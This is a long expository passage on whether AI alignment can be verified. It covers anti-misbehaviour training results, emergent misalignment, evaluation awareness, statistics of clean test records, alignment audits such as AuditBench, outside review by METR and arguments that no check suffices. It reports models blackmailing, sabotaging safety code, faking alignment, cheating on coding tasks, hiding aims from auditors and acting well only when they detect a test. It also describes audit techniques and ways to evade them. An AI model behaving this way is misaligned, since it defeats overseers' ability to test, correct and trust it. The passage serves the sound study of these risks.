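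The researchers obtained the refusals with more reasoning by instructing the model to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. They recorded its responses and removed the instruction before training. The model refused the bait in both sets of examples, so the better result probably came from the reasons it gave.

The advice data are better evidence that a lesson can carry over to new situations. In these conversations a person faces the dilemma and the model can only talk, yet training on them changed what the model did when it had tools and faced a dilemma itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution better, misbehaviour stayed at 19%.

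Kutasov and colleagues are wary of training directly on the traps, because it can improve the test score without improving the model much. In the earlier example, filtering out 80% of the harmful answers cut their share from 1% to about 0.2%. If a developer instead uses that filter as the grader in training, until the model produces nothing the filter catches, about 0.2% of the answers are still harmful. Training has then reduced harm no more than filtering would have, and c has fallen from 80% to zero because the filter catches none of the remaining harmful answers. Training beats a filter only if it also reduces harm that the grader cannot detect. Training on the advice data seems to have done this, since the resulting model did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on traps.

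Training on documents can also make harmful outputs less likely. When the researchers trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for a score, but the tasks in that experiment were also meant to make the model harmless.

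A second set of results comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a short set of principles, the first of which forbids covert action and strategic deception. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to the task, in 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, although a few serious failures remained.

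AI agents can now find such training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried again. They worked on ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery, and their best methods reduced all ten. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains would persist after extensive training on other tasks.

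Finished products have also improved. Jan Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's models became much better aligned in the six months to November 2025, and that OpenAI's and Google's improved at about the same time. His measure is an automated audit, in which one model tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the result. Leike works on alignment at Anthropic, and most of these figures are developers' measurements of their own models. But the reductions are large and come from different companies using different methods.

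### Training that spreads misbehaviour

Training can also raise the chance of harm, sometimes by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by a program with a security flaw that the data didn't point out. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* reports that the model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions on other subjects. When asked for a wish, it answered with a wish to kill humans who were dangerous to it. When someone told it she had had enough of her husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, whereas GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. Other researchers used bad medical or financial advice instead of code and got malicious answers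 40% of the time.

The muffin recipe looks malicious because it is presented as help but would kill somebody. However, the same model often gave a harmless answer to the same question, so it was not consistently pursuing harm.

In a control experiment, Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the hostility largely disappeared. Writing insecure code for a student who needs an example is helpful, unlike slipping it to someone who asked for a working program. Training on code slipped to users in this way seems to make a hostile character more likely, which then appears in conversations that have nothing to do with code.

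Two studies of the networks' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, support this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions in the activations that existed before the harmful training and were shared by four unrelated kinds of it. Removing these directions throughout training reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without the harmful training produced misbehaviour at rates of up to 45.4%. Editing the weights after training did not remove the tendency to misbehave. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of similar features and found mostly stories about villains and domination. This also fits the success of the admirable stories, and another observation by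 Kutasov and colleagues that Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Ordinary commercial training can have the same effect if it rewards cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's own training where those tricks worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious people and to pretend to be aligned. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Later training on human feedback made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

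When researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. They call this technique inoculation prompting. As in the security course, the likely reason is that cheating with permission does not imply a bad character.

Others have had mixed results with inoculation. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a model could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat almost every time and became broadly misaligned. Inoculation reduced its misbehaviour to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat. However, the UK's AI Security Institute measured no benefit in the models it tried.

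Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate a model before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this view, as it spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A reviewer who relied on questioning the model would have wrongly concluded that the inoculation had worked.

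In another experiment, training on documents did link reward hacking to a preference for consequentialist ethics, a connection the model did not already have. Jose and Stastny infer that document training can add an association but, at the scale they tried, cannot break an existing one. They used a single model and far less text than a large developer would, so their result does not contradict Anthropic's success with the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in tasks that encourage it.

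Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is less encouraging. He says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The experiments with the traps are compatible with this, since most of the datasets the researchers tried worked worse than the advice, and they had to search for the one that carried over. Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model to use these methods, scored 0% in the traps. But according to its system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, it cheated on 35% of impossible coding tasks even when instructed to report the problem instead.

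### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose that testers run n independent trials and find no harmful output. If the true rate of harm is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

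If a model produces no harmful outputs in 3,000 trials, its rate of harmful outputs could still be as high as 0.1%, or 10,000 in 10 million uses. To lower that upper bound to one in 10 million, testers would need 30 million trials without a harmful output. Developers can run many tests automatically, but someone or something has to judge each result, and a judge who misses harm will record a harmful output as harmless.

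The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 tests are variations on 30 scenarios, and the model responds in much the same way to every variation, the testers have closer to 30 trials, which gives a bound of about 10%. Changing the names and dates in a scenario adds less information than writing a new scenario.

Above all, the model has to behave in the tests as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines this. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's tests but had realised that it was being tested. Schoen and colleagues found evidence that such awareness changes behaviour. When they edited models' written reasoning, covert actions became rarer if they added remarks about being tested and more common if they removed them. Their training also made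 the models more likely to make such remarks, so some of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% may reflect better recognition of tests.

In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so only the tests it doesn't recognise are informative. The table gives the result for 3,000 clean trials.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Informative trials | Upper bound on the rate of harm | Harmful outputs allowed in 10 million uses |
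|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 90% | 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 99% | 30 | 10% | 1,000,000 |

If the model recognises every test, the tests set no bound on the chance of a harmful output. Testers can estimate the share of tests it recognises by counting how often it mentions a test in its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

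Leike thinks that evaluation awareness explains only a small part of the progress at Anthropic. While developing Opus 4.5, his colleagues found and removed a dataset that was causing much of the awareness. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding much misbehaviour, we would expect more of it to appear when awareness fell. This is good evidence about one model, but Leike says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

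Tests may also overstate how harmfully a model would behave if it knew the consequences were real. In the incidents of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 attacked real organisations partly because they mistook their surroundings for an exercise. A blackmail rate from a contrived scenario also does not estimate how often a model blackmails its users, since few users give it the motive and the means.

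A model could also cause harm only in rare situations. Suppose it misbehaves every time a certain situation arises, which happens once in 100,000 uses. If the testers draw 3,000 trials at random from ordinary use, there is a 97% chance that the situation never comes up. Their bound of 0.1% would be true, because the real rate is only 0.001%. But that rate still means 100 failures in 10 million uses, and those might be the times when the model had access to a bank's payment system. The bound doesn't measure how severe the harm is. If the situation cannot arise in testing, for example because it depends on a later date, no number of trials will reveal the misbehavior.

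A model with hidden harmful aims would act on them only in rare situations that tests are likely to miss, so a clean test record is weak evidence that a model has no such aims. Auditors try to find hidden aims by searching for these situations or by examining the network itself. Some theorists argue that no finite set of tests could rule such aims out.

### Familiar settings and edge cases

The optimistic case rests on developers' ability to write down the values they want in plain English and train a language model to follow them, which seemed out of reach a decade ago. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a programmer who wanted a machine to promote happiness would have to define happiness in code, down to mathematical operators and addresses in memory. Nobody knew how to do this, and much of the early writing on AI risk took the difficulty for granted. A language model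 learns the meaning of "happiness" from how people use the word, so developers don't have to define it in code. The model also usually grasps the intent of a request as well as its literal wording.

On this view, alignment has become tractable but is not solved. Developers still have to choose good values, make sure that nothing overrides them, and get the model to apply them consistently in new situations. But they can now instil values well enough to study how those values fail, and their methods have kept improving. Optimists find even the insecure-code result somewhat encouraging, because a model that generalises from one narrow bad behaviour to a hostile character may also generalise from good examples to a good character. The advice experiment suggests that it can.

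Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares reply in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), under the question *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They grant that current models are mostly helpful. But like the pessimist with the captive alien, they think this cannot distinguish a model that deeply wants to help from one with strange drives that happen to coincide with helpfulness. Evolution "trained" people to pass on their genes, and for most of prehistory they did so fairly well, but then they invented birth control. To find out which kind of model developers have made, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend studying its behaviour in strange or high-pressure situations.

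Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. If a well-meaning model and one with strange drives would both behave well in 99.9% of ordinary conversations, a billion good conversations don't change the odds between them. An edge case can be much more informative. If the well-meaning model would resort to blackmail in 1% of trials and the one with strange drives in 20%, a single instance of blackmail multiplies the odds in favour of strange drives by 20.

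Yudkowsky and Soares take several edge cases as early evidence that a model can know what kindness requires and still not act on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, and one user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in a way that was harder to notice. ChatGPT fed the delusions of vulnerable users, although it readily said when asked that doing so was harmful.

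Their argument is sound about ordinary conversations, and it explains why the number of satisfied users proves little. It is weaker against the experiments, because the traps and audits test models under pressure in edge cases, and misbehaviour there has fallen sharply since the examples on the list. The "strange drives" hypothesis would also fit almost any failure, while the optimists make the riskier prediction that better training will reduce failures in situations it did not cover. So far that prediction has come true in some cases and not in others. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes frontier models from several developers that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, more than a year after the first blackmail results.

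Even researchers who think well of current models do not assume that later ones will be aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. Leike says the field is working "on easy mode" while people can still read and understand what models produce. People need that understanding to write training data and to judge whether an audit has gone well. Without it, improving a model would be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

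### How low is low enough

Premise 2 is false if it means that no process lowers the chance of harm. Part of the measured reductions could come from models recognizing that they are being tested, or from developers having an interest in the results they measure. But neither easily explains why training a model on advice about other people's dilemmas should change its own conduct, or why the detail of the reasoning in the training examples should matter so much. Training can also raise the chance of harm, as training on insecure code did, but developers can learn to use a process that reliably moves the rate in either direction.

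The second claim, that no process can be shown to lower the chance enough, depends on how the model is used. A rate of 0.1% may be acceptable for a writing assistant whose user reads every draft. But a developer whose service handles 10 million requests a day needs a rate below one in 3.65 billion to expect less than one catastrophic output a year. To show this by testing alone, she would have to run about 11 billion independent trials without a catastrophic output, and the model would have to be unable to distinguish them from real use. No developer has evidence of that kind. For stakes this high, the claim is true of current training and testing, and a developer who wants more assurance has to get it from another source, such as examining the model itself or limiting what its outputs can do.

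## Whether a language model can itself be reviewed

Most of the evidence that training works comes from the companies that do the training, but in a review someone else has to do the checking. The nearest equivalent to review for a language model is an alignment audit, in which investigators, ideally people who did not build the model, look into whether it has aims or habits that its developers did not intend. Because an audit examines the model itself, its findings bear on every answer the model later gives.

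### How an alignment audit works

Auditors usually begin by talking to the model. They ask about its aims, put it in situations that might bring out a bad habit, and vary the wording and the role they give it. A model that has learned to conceal something will probably deny it, so auditors also use methods that bypass its usual way of answering. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, perhaps "What I usually hide is", and the model continues from there. Another method makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret when it answers as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else. Auditors sometimes drop the chat format and have the model continue raw text.

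Auditors who have the training data can search it for examples that might have taught the model a bad habit, such as those in which graders rewarded flattery. This can help them explain behaviour that they could only observe by talking to the model. However, nobody can read all the data, and its effects are hard to predict. An auditor who found the 6,000 insecure programs in the experiment by Betley's team would have expected the model to write insecure code, but probably not to suggest poisoned muffins.

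Auditors can also get evidence from interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites the thousands of activations at one point in a text as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Many features are active mainly when the text is about a recognisable subject, so an auditor can see which subjects the model is representing while it answers an ordinary question.

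Auditors can also change the activations. To build a steering vector, they record the activations for pairs of contrasting texts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and take the average difference:

v = mean(activations for honest answers) − mean(activations for dishonest answers)

Auditors then add the vector v to the activations while the model writes, and check whether its output reveals anything it didn't before. These methods produce only leads, because a feature for deception may be active when the model is deceiving someone or when the user has asked about a spy novel. The auditor has to test the model's behaviour to find out which.

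### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can test an audit the way the *British Medical Journal* tested its referees, by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a blind study in which teams searched a model for an objective its trainers had planted. The study also introduced the technique of having a model write the user's next message. But it tested only one model with one hidden objective, so it cannot show how often audits succeed in general.

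Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The others learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way.

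At first the models often confessed when asked. The researchers collected the prompts that had led to confessions, rewrote the answers to reveal nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. For half the models they also penalised the original confessions, which made those models better at keeping the secret.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each audited model 16 times with each set of tools.

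| What the auditing agent could use | Runs in which it identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and records of conversations from Petri, an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a second model that writes many prefills | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a second model that sets up many user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a second model that writes many raw texts to continue | 58.0% |

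The methods in the last three rows gave the agent no advantage when it had to write each prompt itself. They worked when a second model supplied a large and varied set of prompts.

The averages combine very different results for the two kinds of training. With the best tool, the agent identified the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents. The tools helped only modestly on the models trained on demonstrations, and hardly at all when training had also penalised confessions. Accidental faults are probably more like those learned from demonstrations, since nobody writes documents describing them.

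Interpretability tools gave the auditing agent little help. On the easiest group of models, the tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models trained by demonstration they made almost no difference, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group. This was partly because of how the agent used the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced useful evidence often failed to help the agent, because it seldom used them, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or did not turn the evidence into a guess. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools.

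The test was also easier than a real audit because the agent started with the information that every model had something hidden in it. Since the test included no models without something hidden, the detection rates also don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag one. But 25,000 tokens is a short investigation, and a company worried about a model could pay for thousands of longer ones.

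### System cards, risk reports and outside evaluators

By late 2026, alongside audits, developers were publishing a system card with each major model, and Anthropic was also publishing a risk report every three to six months on both its released and unreleased models. In the 186-page August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported.

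The company disclosed unflattering information in that report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also admitted to an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed earlier. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called some of the disclosures alarming but credited the company for making them, on the assumption that it had not left out the worst. Readers of a self-published report have to make that assumption, which an outside evaluator is supposed to make unnecessary.

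Some evaluators can check much more than others. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and could read its written reasoning. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR took no payment. It drafted the summary for the system card, and Anthropic could edit the draft before METR approved the final text. METR was assessing the model's ability to do AI research, not searching for hidden aims.

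In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Evaluators sometimes send work back, much as a journal asks for a new draft. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

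Evaluators' access improved in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was starting to get access like an employee's, and that the security organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators. Anthropic expects evaluators, among other things, to have expertise in how tests can go wrong and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

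### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold if its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review and did not see the unredacted evidence.

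The public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

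METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found that they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. The public report had therefore understated the acceleration near the threshold, where the difference mattered most. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

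METR could make this criticism because it had seen far more than the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes measurements from each stage of training, the computing power used, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, so it was inspecting the company's records.

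The public saw much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, the reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause of the acceleration. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, since a safety review that speeds up every competitor would partly defeat its purpose. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

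The evidence that remained public does not settle the question. The main published measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, rose 1.9 times as fast as it had before October 2025, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers have to take METR's word that the hidden evidence supports a figure near two.

METR's independence also has limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It had also said that the practices used in a 2025 review would not withstand a developer who tried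 to game them.

### Government testing before release

A June 2026 US executive order asks companies to show powerful new models to the government before releasing them. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had settled on a voluntary framework for testing the models' ability to break into computer systems. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House had disclosed neither the framework document nor the measures the testers would use. In September the administration reached an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for the records, but it later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

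These tests mainly measure what a model can do if someone directs it to attack. That matters for misuse, but a model could be very good at hacking and have no wish to harm anyone, or be poor at hacking and still wish to do harm.

Government testing can reveal bad conduct by a model. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute and used them to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. Bot Mutiny reports that the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

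Governments can also stop a release, which no outside evaluator can do. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

### Comparison with audit and change control

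| | Financial audit | Change control on the space shuttle | Outside review of a leading AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | A separate firm, which the company pays | Testers with their own boss, and a second contractor | Unpaid nonprofits that depend on the developer for access |
| Agreed standards | Accounting rules that apply to every company | Written requirements for the software | Each developer's own policy, and unpublished government tests |
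| Access | Invoices and contracts, and answers direct from banks | All the code and the history of every change | From a few days with the model to weeks with internal records |
| Time allowed | Part of every financial year | Up to 28 months for an update | About two weeks before a release, or eleven for a special study |
| Power to stop | The firm can refuse to sign | A board can reject the change | None for evaluators, some for governments |

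METR is in one respect more independent than an accounting firm, because it takes no fee. But the law requires a listed company to have an audit, while an AI developer can decline to invite METR back.

The lack of standards did the most harm in the August case. METR and Anthropic agreed fairly closely about the numbers but disagreed about how to report a figure of 1.97 against a threshold of two. Accountants have argued about such borderline cases for decades and written rules for many of them. No comparable body has written rules for measuring the acceleration of research, let alone for how thoroughly an auditor should search a model for hidden aims.

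Review also comes late. METR published its judgement about the models of 15 July almost four months afterwards. A power to block releases would not fully solve this, because employees can use a model for months before the public hears of it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased one. The shuttle's boards approved software before it flew, and a comparable rule for AI would have to require approval before a model's first use inside the company.

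Outsiders also don't reliably check whether problems have been fixed. In Fagan's inspections, the moderator had to confirm that the programmer had corrected each error. When METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the live system, but METR had not verified this.

### What a clean audit is worth

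Outsiders now examine language models and companies' claims about them, and their findings have some effect, so the literal claim that these models have no review process is out of date. But it is hard to know what to conclude when the outsiders find nothing.

If a model has a hidden aim with probability h before an audit, the audit would detect that aim with probability d, and auditors never report a hidden aim in a model that has none, then the formula for the harmful share that gets past review also gives the probability of a hidden aim after a clean result, with h in place of p and d in place of c. When h is 10% and d is 58%, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the probability to about 4.5%. When d is 86.6%, the agent's best result on any group of models, the probability falls to 1.5%. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would require an audit that detects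 99.91% of hidden aims.

Repeating the audit would not remove the auditor's blind spots. The auditing agent in AuditBench, using chat alone, identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. The models in that test tried to evade the auditor only in the ways the researchers had trained them to. Nobody has measured d for a model that plans its own concealment.

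A low h can make up for a weak audit, as it does with human authors, but nobody knows h for a new language model. Someone who estimates h at one in a million can accept an ordinary audit, but someone who estimates it at one in three would still put the probability at about 17% after a clean audit with the best tool.

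## Arguments that no process could ever be enough

Premise 3 is that nobody can solve alignment for language models without a process that makes their output trustworthy. Several philosophers and computer scientists argue that no such process is possible, and some offer mathematical proofs.

### Rules that fit the same record

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a 2025 essay in Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie for its own ends. Until that moment the two rules produce identical answers. The argument has three steps:

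1. Researchers can observe a model in only a finite number of situations.
2. Any finite record of good behaviour fits a rule that is aligned everywhere, but it also fits infinitely many rules that go wrong only in situations nobody has observed.
3. The record therefore cannot show which rule the model has learned.

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. Arvan thinks it also defeats interpretability, because researchers who study a network's internals still see only how those internals behave in the situations they test. No model has ever held power over humanity, so researchers can only simulate that situation.

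Arvan also concludes that a model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned, because there are far more misaligned rules than aligned ones. This does not follow, because the rules cannot all be equally probable: infinitely many equal probabilities would add up to more than one. The same reasoning would show that gravity will almost certainly stop working, since there is one theory on which it never stops and another for every date on which it might.

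Suppose an observer gives a probability of 1/2 to the rule "always be honest". She divides the rest among rules that turn dishonest on the first, second and third days, and so on, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The dishonest rules not ruled out after ten honest days had a combined initial probability of 1/2,048, against 1/2 for permanent honesty. She should now be about 99.9% sure that the model will stay honest.

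A model without power gives the same answers whether it is permanently honest or follows the rule "be honest until you have power", so observing it for longer doesn't change the odds between the two. Those odds depend on what training tends to produce. Nothing in training would lead a network to store an arbitrary date for ending its honesty, but a model that already had aims of its own would have a reason to wait for power.

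Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a more precise version of the argument for models that can detect a test. Two hypotheses about a model, A and B, are indistinguishable if

P(D | A) = P(D | B)

for every set of results D that the tests could produce. Let A be a model that behaves well everywhere. Let B copy A whenever it detects a sign of a test, and behave differently otherwise. If every test contains such a sign, A and B produce the same results with the same probabilities, and the results leave the odds between them unchanged.

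Santos-Grueiro also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to act like B. It complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and less reliably when the signal was indirect. This shows that such models can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. On this account, tests are still useful because they find faults and measure compliance in the conditions they cover. Santos-Grueiro thinks that evidence from inside the model could distinguish A from B, which Arvan denies.

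### Intel's division circuits

Arvan's argument would apply equally to a processor's division circuit. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, and a machine that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. A circuit could therefore pass any feasible set of tests and still give a wrong answer for a pair nobody tried.

Intel had this problem in 1994, when its Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions because a table in the circuit lacked a few entries. The recall cost $475 million. Intel then turned to formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that the design meets its specification. It went the next thirty years without another major recall over a mistake in a processor's logic.

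The proof covers every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has ever divided. So people can know what a system will do in situations they have not observed, if they can reason from something better than a record of its behaviour.

A language model's weights offer better evidence than the record of its behaviour, at least in principle. A network with fixed weights is a mathematical function with no clock, so it can get the date only from its input. If one network would lie when the input shows a date in 2026 and another would not, their weights must differ. A complete list of the weights would therefore distinguish the two networks even if their behaviour so far has been identical. Researchers cannot yet work out from the weights which rule a network follows, but this is a limit of present understanding rather than of logic.

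Intel's engineers had two further advantages. They could define a correct quotient exactly, whereas nobody can do that for harm. They also knew why the circuit should work. It repeats one step that produces a few digits of the quotient at a time, so proving that this step always preserves the right relation between the digits and the remainder covers every division. Nobody designed a language model's steps or can say what relation each one should preserve.

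A proof doesn't require a designer, because a program can treat a trained network as a long formula and calculate which outputs are possible for a given range of inputs. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. In the worst case, all known methods take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The division circuit therefore refutes the claim that people can only test a system, but it doesn't provide a method that works for a language model.

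### A checker for every program

A different argument starts from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, as is the case with "never gives a harmful answer".

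*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a program built to fool the checker:

1. Suppose that a checker V can read the code of any program and always reports correctly, after a finite time, whether the program behaves well.
2. Write a program M that contains V and runs it on M's own code. A program can obtain a copy of its own code, so this is possible.
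3. If V reports that M behaves well, M does something harmful. If V reports that M behaves badly, M does something harmless and stops.
4. V is wrong about M in both cases, so no such checker exists.

The conclusion covers only checkers that must give the right answer for every program. Someone may still be able to prove a particular program safe. For example, it is easy to prove that a program is harmless if it prints "I can't help with that" for every input.

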